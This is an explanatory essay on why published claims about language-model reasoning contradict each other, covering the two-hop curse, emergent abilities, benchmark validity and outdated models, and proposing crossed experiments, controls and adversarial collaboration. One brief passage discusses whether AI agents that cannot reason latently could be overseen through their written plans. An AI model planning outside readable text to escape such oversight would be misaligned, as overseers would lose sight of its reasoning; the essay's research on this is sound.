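| General conclusion in the abstract | Models "lack a general capability for latent multihop reasoning" | Models are "undeniably capable of latent two-hop reasoning" |

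"The Two-Hop Curse" (2024) stated in its abstract that models failed to combine facts that came from different documents. In the body, it called the picture "nuanced", because models could combine facts they had seen together, and it presented the curse as a conjecture. But its title left out the separate documents, and the last sentence of its abstract extended the failure to language models in general.

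Changing the pair of facts was enough to reverse the headline finding, without a newer model. The decisive new experiment paired one invented fact with one real one and used Llama 3 8B, which the team had already tested in 2024.

It is also easy to read too much into the 2025 phrase "undeniably capable," which describes what models *can* do, not how often they do it. One of the researchers later wrote in an online discussion that they had not meant to suggest that this kind of reasoning simply works.

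In 2024 the team suggested that if models cannot reason without writing, people could oversee AI agents more easily, because the agents would have to plan in readable text. In 2025 they warned that the failed experiment, taken alone, could mislead people into relying on that kind of oversight.

### Old wording in circulation

Copies and citations of a paper do not change when the paper is revised. Berglund and colleagues removed "a basic failure of logical deduction" from their abstract and added that models can reverse a fact when it appears in the prompt. A page on the website of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, still has the older abstract.

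The two-hop paper's first title is also still in use. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) appeared a year after the retitled version but lists the work as "The two-hop curse". This is weak evidence that the researchers missed the revision, since a reference list may preserve the title under which someone first saved a paper. They also use "curse" for a failure with newly taught facts, which the revised version still reports. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) groups the two curses as "striking and systematic failures", but specifies that they occur in controlled synthetic settings. In both papers, specialists kept the condition in the text, but someone who sees only the old title in the reference list gets the general claim.

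### From "may not be" to "are"

The dispute over sudden abilities shows how a result can lose its conditions between a paper and a press account. In their abstract, Schaeffer and colleagues limited their explanation to "a particular task and model family" and to fixed model outputs, and concluded that emergent abilities "may not be a fundamental property of scaling AI models". In one figure caption, however, they wrote without qualification that emergent abilities "are created by the researcher's chosen metrics".

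*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) has a question as its title. Ten days after it appeared, the institute for human-centred AI at Stanford, where the paper was written, published an article about it under the headline *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), which turned the question into a statement. In the article, Schaeffer, who co-wrote the paper, says of larger models that "we don't have evidence" that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts. The line below the headline presents this lack of evidence as a finding that language models "are not greater than the sum of their parts".

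Schaeffer shares responsibility with the article's writer. He told Stanford HAI that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric", a stronger claim than any in the paper's abstract. According to the article, the metrics without emergence show continuous, linear growth in ability. But the researchers had found only that most metrics showed no emergence, which would also be true on tasks where no model improved.

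The article concludes that nobody needs to worry about creating artificial general intelligence by accident, because people should be able to foresee it. This does not follow from the experiments, which did not test whether any measure could predict an ability in advance. Wei pointed out this gap.

### Attention and vague terms

A short, surprising title is easy to remember and repeat, so researchers have a reason to write one whether the result is positive or negative. The joke reply to Apple's paper on puzzles reached a huge audience even though the reply contained errors. Bowman argued that researchers, in a well-meant response to hype, often play down the field's successes and so make false claims about what the best systems can't do. Gringras and Salahshoor preregistered a prediction that positive and negative findings would differ, but their data did not confirm it.

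Anecdotes and one expert's judgment are weak evidence that attention causes overstatement. A surprising result might have drawn just as much attention under a dull title. A proper test would compare how often people share and cite similar results with bold and cautious titles.

Vague terms leave plenty of room for contradictory titles. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Reasoning was among the most common subjects, at 18.5%. The reviewers found definitions of what was being measured for 78.2% of the benchmarks, but judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. Only about two benchmarks in five therefore had a widely agreed definition.

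The same review found that only 16.0% of the benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This omission matters most when scores differ only slightly on a short test such as AIME. Bean and colleagues also found that 81.3% of the benchmarks used exact match for at least some of their scoring. Exact match is the scoring rule at issue in the dispute over whether models gain abilities suddenly.

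These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also covers only papers that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark, so researchers who use existing benchmarks may do better or worse.

### Limited access to models

Researchers often can't run the models they want to write about, as Schaeffer and colleagues found, and often can't search the models' training text. Developers have also been disclosing less. According to the 2026 AI Index, which Gringras and Salahshoor cite, the average score on an index of developer transparency fell from 58 to 40 over its last two releases.

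They also found many papers that tested a weaker model when a stronger one from the same family was available, such as GPT-4o mini when GPT-4o was already out. They did not investigate why researchers chose these models, though cost and access are plausible reasons. Even if limited access led a team to test a small model, the team could still have named that model in the title instead of writing "LLMs".

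### Models that age before publication

Even an accurate general claim can be out of date by the time anyone reads it. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) examined 1,845 publications, many of them medical, that evaluated language models, and found that the median age of the newest model in each was 474 days. The table also shows how often the developer had released a successor before the publication appeared.

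| Year of publication | Median age of the newest model tested | Published after a successor's release |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 246 days | 68.9% |
| 2024 | 482 days | 90.4% |
| 2025 | 557 days | 91.9% |
| 2026, to 28 November | 531 days | 97.0% |

The median model age fell slightly in 2026, but the share of studies overtaken by a newer model still rose because developers release models so often. Preprints, which researchers post without waiting for peer review, had a median of 218 days, compared with about 505 for journal articles. Much of the reasoning research first appears as preprints, so its lag is probably closer to 218 days.

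Faster peer review would help only a little. For the journal articles with a usable submission date, the newest model in the paper was a median of 299 days old when the journal received it, and publication took a median of 137 more days. Gabashvili found that among articles published after a successor's release, 80.6% had also been submitted after that release. The 299 days may include a late start, slow experiments or rejections by other journals, which the data do not separate.

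*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) used a different collection and also found that the lag is growing. By mid-2026, medical papers appeared an average of about six quarters after the release of the newest model family they named. If researchers had kept studying the 2023 mix of families, the average would have been nearly 11 quarters. Researchers are moving to newer models, but more slowly than developers release them.

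A model's age is only a rough guide to how much ability a study misses. Gringras and Salahshoor instead used an index from Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one scale. The median paper's best model was 10.45 points below the strongest one available at the time of testing, which is more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. But most papers did not give a test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate it. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and whose model had an index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Researchers who report dates may also choose better models, so the typical gap is uncertain.

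An old result can still be correct, and a newer model might fail the same test. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 publications, argues that results from much older systems do harm when the wording of a conclusion implies something about present ability. For example, "GPT-4 rarely chains two facts without written steps" would still be true today, but "language models rarely chain two facts" would not, because newer models such as Gemini 3 Pro do much better.

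*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning on natural facts* reports the January 2026 test that compared those two models. Although the word "recent" will go out of date, the title includes most of the test's conditions: the number of steps, the lack of written reasoning and the kind of facts.

### More papers to check

The number of papers has grown much faster than the number of people who can check them. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that monthly submissions to the preprint server arXiv rose from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, roughly doubling in eight years and then again in two. On 1 October 2026, arXiv began limiting each submitter to two new papers a month, which Boboris calls a stopgap while arXiv works out how to handle papers written with AI tools.

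Submissions then reached a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The headline is correct, but October is a day longer than September, and submissions per day rose by only about 1%. One month's figures also aren't enough to tell how many papers would have arrived without the cap.

It is reasonable to infer that more papers make contradictory titles more likely and leave less time to check each one, but these totals cover every subject on arXiv, and nobody has used them to measure contradictions. Avasthi (2026), a critic of the cap, reports that submissions in arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years. Avasthi argues that research done quickly with AI tools is still science, and that the cap ties the pace of publication to how much time volunteer moderators have.

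### The case for bold titles

A bold title gives other researchers a specific claim to challenge. After the reversal curse paper, several teams learned much more about when the failure occurs by varying the answer format, the training text and where the model got the fact. Criticism of Apple's puzzle paper also led to corrections.

The name "two-hop curse" has also stayed useful even though its general claim did not hold up. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* reports that a small change to the training data, adding examples that map each bridge entity to itself, let models in artificial settings answer new two-hop questions. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* traces the failure to fine-tuning, which stores a new fact as an answer to give rather than an entity to look up. When new facts were written into the model differently, it combined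 them more often than facts it had already learned. In the online discussion of the two-hop paper, a reader defended the search for simple, striking failures, arguing that they show where it is wrong to think of models as weaker versions of people.

Bold claims led to good research in these cases, but the boldness may not have been necessary. Other teams might have followed up such surprising results even under plainer titles. The team that made the two-hop claim also made the main correction to it, after running a further experiment.

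Rapid contradiction is a good sign when later work identifies the condition that explains why the results differ, as it did for facts in the prompt and facts learned in training. People outside the field benefit less. The Stanford article was still online under its original headline in 2026, three years after researchers began to dispute what the paper showed.

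## Ways to settle such disputes sooner

Balesni and colleagues took a year to reverse their headline finding on two-hop questions, though they could have run the decisive experiment in 2024. Other disputes over reasoning also lasted longer than necessary because nobody had run an easy check, or because neither side had said what result would prove it wrong.

### Testing the rival setups together

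The most direct way to find which part of a setup causes a disagreement is to *cross* the setups, running every combination of the disputed choices in one study and keeping everything else fixed. A two-hop question combines two facts, each of which can be invented or real, so there are four pairings. In 2024, Balesni and colleagues tested only the two in which both facts were of the same kind. A grid of all four would have shown the two missing pairings at the start, one of which later changed their minds and one of which is still untested.

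Crossing choices also shows when one changes the effect of another. Ariel and colleagues reworded the sentence that asks a model for its final answer, under both the requested and the forced baseline. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, rewording changed which of two models gained more from chain-of-thought in 13% of pairs under the requested baseline, but in only 1% under the forced one. When the request did not mention working, the models gave long answers to nearly every question. With that wording, switching baselines reversed the order of half the pairs, so the ranking under one baseline was almost useless for predicting the ranking under the other.

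Testing every combination of four disputed choices with two options each requires 16 versions of an experiment, and eight such choices require 256. Researchers can reduce the number by varying only the choices on which the conflicting papers differ.

### Controls for false failures and false successes

A *positive control* is a task that the tester already knows the model can do. If the model fails it, the test is faulty. The cybersecurity benchmark that cut off every answer at the first line break would have marked Qwen3.6 wrong even on 2 + 2, so one such question would have exposed the problem.

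A control is more useful the more closely it resembles the real test. In the January 2026 test on facts linked by a number, Ryan Greenblatt found that models scored near chance on four-hop questions. As a control, Greenblatt also gave Claude Opus 4.5 a table of the possible answers for each link. When the prompt repeated the question and tables, the model answered all of the two- and three-hop questions and more than 75% of the four-hop ones correctly without written steps, according to *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*. The format of the four-hop questions therefore does not explain its low score on the real test. The control is easier in one respect, since the model can match text in a table instead of recalling facts.

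*Shortcut controls* guard against spurious successes. The document search behind SOCRATES is thorough, but it is demanding and left a lopsided set of questions. Greenblatt used a less demanding method, choosing questions for which the most common answer would rarely be right. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model that should be decent at guessing, scored very low on them. This is good evidence that guessing does not work, but it does not rule out that a stronger model has read a particular combination.

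### Scores that others can recompute

Reporting results under several scoring rules would have shortened the dispute over whether models gain abilities suddenly. Rescoring existing answers takes almost no effort. Ariel and colleagues scored every answer twice, once strictly and once accepting correct answers in the wrong format. Human raters confirmed 98.1% of the answers that only the lenient rule had accepted. Adding a second baseline requires generating new answers, but forced answers are only a few words long.

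Ariel and colleagues also estimated the practical effect of using the wrong baseline. They considered a team that can use chain-of-thought for only a third of its models and wants to choose those that gain most. If the team will request short answers from the rest but ranks its models by gains over forced answers, it loses 13.2 points per chosen model on MATH-500, compared with the best possible choice. Correcting each gain for the model's share of long answers cut that loss to 0.8 points. A sample of 50 questions was enough to estimate the share. Reporting more scores gives researchers more results to choose a headline from, so they should name their main measure before running the test.

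Releasing the raw outputs lets critics apply rules that the original team did not think of. Schaeffer and colleagues could rescore LaMDA only because its outputs were public. When Ivanova and colleagues reanalysed the school problems with new numbers, they had each model's total but no record of which questions it had solved, so they had to assume that a model was equally likely to solve every question.

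That assumption affects the result. For a model that averages 79 out of 100, it gives a standard deviation of

√(100 × 0.79 × 0.21) ≈ 4.1

Suppose instead that the model always solves 58 of the questions and has an even chance on the other 42. It still averages 79, but the standard deviation is

√(42 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 3.2

The observed figure for Gemma 2 9B was 3.0, which looks surprisingly low under the first assumption and ordinary under the second. Results for each question would have shown which assumption was closer to the truth.

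Hochlehnert and colleagues released all their code, prompts and outputs, so anyone can check their retest of published models. The main risk of publishing test questions is that later models will train on them. To reduce this risk for one question set, Greenblatt published the program that generates the questions, but removed the questions and asked readers not to post them.

### Repeating a test and naming its scope

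Rerunning a test on each new model keeps people from assuming that GPT-4's successors share its failures. It can also confirm that a failure persists, as when *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* found the compositionality gap in newer models. If scoring is automatic, the main cost of a rerun is the model's fees.

A newer model is not always better. On Greenblatt's questions, Claude Opus 4 did better than Opus 4.5, and a reader suggested that the later model, which costs a third as much, might be smaller. Some tests also become impossible to repeat exactly. Ariel and colleagues report that users can no longer switch off reasoning in the flagship models of three leading developers.

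Stating a finding's scope in the title adds a few words. A title such as "GPT-4o fails to combine two facts learned in separate documents" would have prevented most of the confusion over the two-hop curse. So far, the evidence for this remedy consists of examples like this one.

### A forecast about uranium and Euler

A written prediction stops people from deciding afterwards that they had expected the result. In January 2023 the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would continue to have trouble combining facts without chain-of-thought. Gao turned this into two questions on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, and set a deadline at the start of 2026. One question, *Will a big transformer LM compose these facts without chain of thought*, was whether a model could add the atomic number of uranium to Euler's age at death. The harder question was whether a model could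 name the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube.

Gao's rules for the first question were fairly precise. The model had to be a transformer much like those of the time and could not write out any steps. Nobody could train it on questions that combined unrelated facts or include examples of such questions in the prompt, but other prompting was allowed. The answer had to be right at temperature zero. Gao also asked people not to post the answer, in case future models learned it.

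Greenblatt tested both questions, as well as sets of similar ones.

| | Sum of two numbers | Element with that atomic number |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gao's question | 128 of 128 | 0 of 128 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Gao's question | 128 of 128 | About 80% with filler, 20% without |
| Claude Opus 4.5, similar questions | 85.7% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, similar questions | 89.0% | 36.0% |

Greenblatt concluded that Gao's prediction was wrong and that both questions should resolve as yes. The case for the first is strong, because Opus 4.5 needed no examples and a model that is right 128 times in a row with random sampling will almost certainly be right at temperature zero. Before that market closed, traders put the chance of a yes at 90%, though the decision was up to Gao.

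The harder question depends on Gemini 3 Pro alone. Greenblatt normally gave the model 20 worked examples to stop it from reasoning, and concedes that the rules probably weren't meant to allow them. At temperature zero it reasoned anyway, so Greenblatt used a slightly higher temperature and kept only the replies without reasoning, all eight of which were correct. Greenblatt also found that a different opening for the reply stopped the model from reasoning on this question. Someone who accepts these workarounds and the filler can fairly answer yes.

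The required success rate on similar questions was also unclear. When an early Gemini model got the first question right, Gao quickly found another sum that it got badly wrong. Gao then explained that the combined score should be close to

P(facts correct) × P(arithmetic correct)

which would be about 98% for a good model. A score of 96% would be fine, but 70% would mean that something was wrong. Greenblatt's 86% to 89% falls between the two. The ban on examples hardly affects this point, since Opus 4.5 scored 84.7% without any when the prompt repeated the question five times. With neither examples nor repeats, it scored 64.7%.

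The exact question, the deadline and the ban on written steps made it possible to settle Gao's forecast. With a few more minutes of work in 2023, Gao could have removed most of the remaining room for argument by listing the allowed prompts and requiring, for example, 90% accuracy on 200 new questions from a stated template.

### Agreeing on a test with an opponent

A forecast commits only the person who makes it, but in an *adversarial collaboration*, researchers who disagree design a test together. *Bioethics and the value of disagreement* credits the method to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who was frustrated by scholars who talked past each other. The opponents identify exactly where they disagree, agree on what evidence would resolve it, gather that evidence together and publish jointly, whoever is right. If the Apple team had worked with an opponent, that person would have had a strong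 reason to check that the river-crossing puzzles had solutions.

In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations, mostly in psychology and economics. Most found the work harder than usual, largely because they had to justify every choice of method to an opponent. Most also thought the result was better than their other work, and none thought it was worse. About 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% that they had not, and 41% that it was complicated, and nobody said that the results favoured the other side.

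The respondents were judging their own work, and all had finished or nearly finished a project, so the survey probably makes the method look better than it is. Some answers are still useful for disputes over language models. One participant discovered that a choice in their own team's analysis had partly caused the contradiction with its rivals. Neutral arbiters could see how each team, working alone, would have made choices that led to confident and opposite results.

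The best-known recent case, *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), compared the two theories by recording brain activity in 256 people as they looked at pictures for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Supporters of both theories agreed beforehand on the predictions and the criteria for passing, and neutral teams collected and analysed the data.

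Global neuronal workspace theory predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when a picture appeared and another when it vanished. The second burst was generally missing. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as the picture was visible, but they did not. Weak equipment is unlikely to explain the missing burst, because the study had positive controls. The prefrontal cortex responded strongly when the same pictures appeared, and other areas responded when they vanished. The evidence against integrated information theory was less secure because few electrodes covered the early visual areas.

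The project did not name a winner. Ferrante and colleagues left the verdict to their readers, and *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that supporters of the workspace theory published their own interpretation of the data. Researchers outside the project had not agreed to the test and could reject it. The New York Times (2025) reports that Lau, who has a rival theory, doubted that the project tested the theories meaningfully. Lau then helped write an open letter, signed by 124 experts, that criticised the experiment and called integrated information theory pseudoscience.

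Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* recounts that Kahneman, who advised the project, thought such work could be valuable even if the opponents never changed their minds, because everyone else might. By that standard the experiment did fairly well, since the results contradicted at least one prediction from each theory that its own supporters had approved.

A later project on consciousness tries to avoid an argument over how to add up the results. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* describes how the supporters of each theory register their predictions, which the consortium will compare by a Bayesian method chosen in advance. In its simplest form, such a comparison uses the rule

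new odds = old odds × P(result | theory A) / P(result | theory B)

If a result was 90% likely under theory A and 30% likely under theory B, observing it triples the odds of A relative to B. Readers can then adjust their beliefs by a definite amount, even if the result doesn't settle the dispute.

There is little sign that anyone has tried a full adversarial collaboration on language models. None of the 17 publications that Isch and colleagues list is about language models, but their search dates from 2022, when most of these disputes had barely begun. *Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (2026) cites cases in ecology, law and philosophy, among other fields, but none on language models. Someone may still have tried one, since these are only two lists. In this field, one team still usually publishes, another replies, and the first revises its paper.

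### A design for the puzzle dispute

The dispute over Apple's puzzles would suit the method well, because a computer can check every answer. One side holds that models' reasoning collapses on larger puzzles, while the other attributes the failures to output limits and the required answer format. The design below is an example that neither side has agreed to.

The testers use the Tower of Hanoi with 4, 6, 8 and 10 disks, Checker Jumping with 2, 4, 6 and 8 checkers of each colour, and River Crossing with 2 to 5 pairs and a boat for three. Before the test, a search program confirms that every puzzle has a solution. The model answers in three formats:

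- It lists all the moves.
- It writes a program, which the testers run on solvable starting positions that they choose afterwards.
- It receives a position from partway through a puzzle and gives only the next move.

Each format has budgets of 16,000, 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. The longest list, for ten disks, needs about 10,000 tokens, so it fits even the smallest budget. As a positive control, the model also gets a correct list of 1,023 moves and has to copy it. If it stops early or makes mistakes while copying, its failures on long lists are weak evidence about its reasoning.

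With 100 answers for each combination, the test needs 10,800 answers per model. At an average of 20,000 tokens each, that is 216 million tokens, or about $2,200 at an assumed price of $10 per million. Both sides sign a table like this one before anyone runs the test.

| Result on the larger puzzles | What it counts against |
|---|---|
| With a larger budget, at least 80% of lists are right | A collapse of reasoning at that size |
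| Fewer than 20% of lists are right at any budget, but the model copies long lists correctly | Output limits as the cause |
| At least 80% of programs work, but fewer than 20% of lists do | The claim that the model does not know a general method |
| The next move brings the puzzle closer to its goal in fewer than 80% of positions | The length of the answer as the cause |

Results between the thresholds count against neither side. The third format matters because even rare errors can ruin a long list of moves. A sample of 100 positions cannot reliably distinguish a model that gets 99.8% of moves right from one that gets 98%, but it can show whether a model often gets the next move wrong.

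The sides would still have to agree, before they see the programs, on whether trying every possible move counts as reasoning. A program can solve all these puzzles that way without any insight into the particular puzzle, and Lawsen's side might count that as reasoning while Apple's side might not.

### Closed data, disputed words and short-lived models

As long as developers keep their training text private, outsiders cannot fully rule out that a model is recalling answers from it. Developers could help without publishing the text by searching it for a test's questions and reporting the number of matches, though outsiders would have to trust that number.

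No experiment can decide what "planning" or "reasoning" ought to mean. Isch and colleagues observe that some scientific conflicts are illusory because researchers use the same word for different things and never find out. Opponents who have to agree on what counts as a pass will at least discover early if they mean different things. They can then test both meanings and report a result for each.

Speed is a harder problem. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* argues that an old debate needs a long programme of experiments, substantial funding and the willingness of all the opponents. According to Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023), the consciousness project presented its first results about five years after the funder launched the programme. A language model study that began in December 2021 and took as long would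 now be reporting results on models older than ChatGPT.

Experiments on language models need no patients or brain scanners, so the puzzle test could run in days. Negotiating the rules would take most of the time, but opponents would need to do it only once if they agreed on a procedure instead of a single experiment. A program could then generate new puzzles for each major model and apply the same table to the results.
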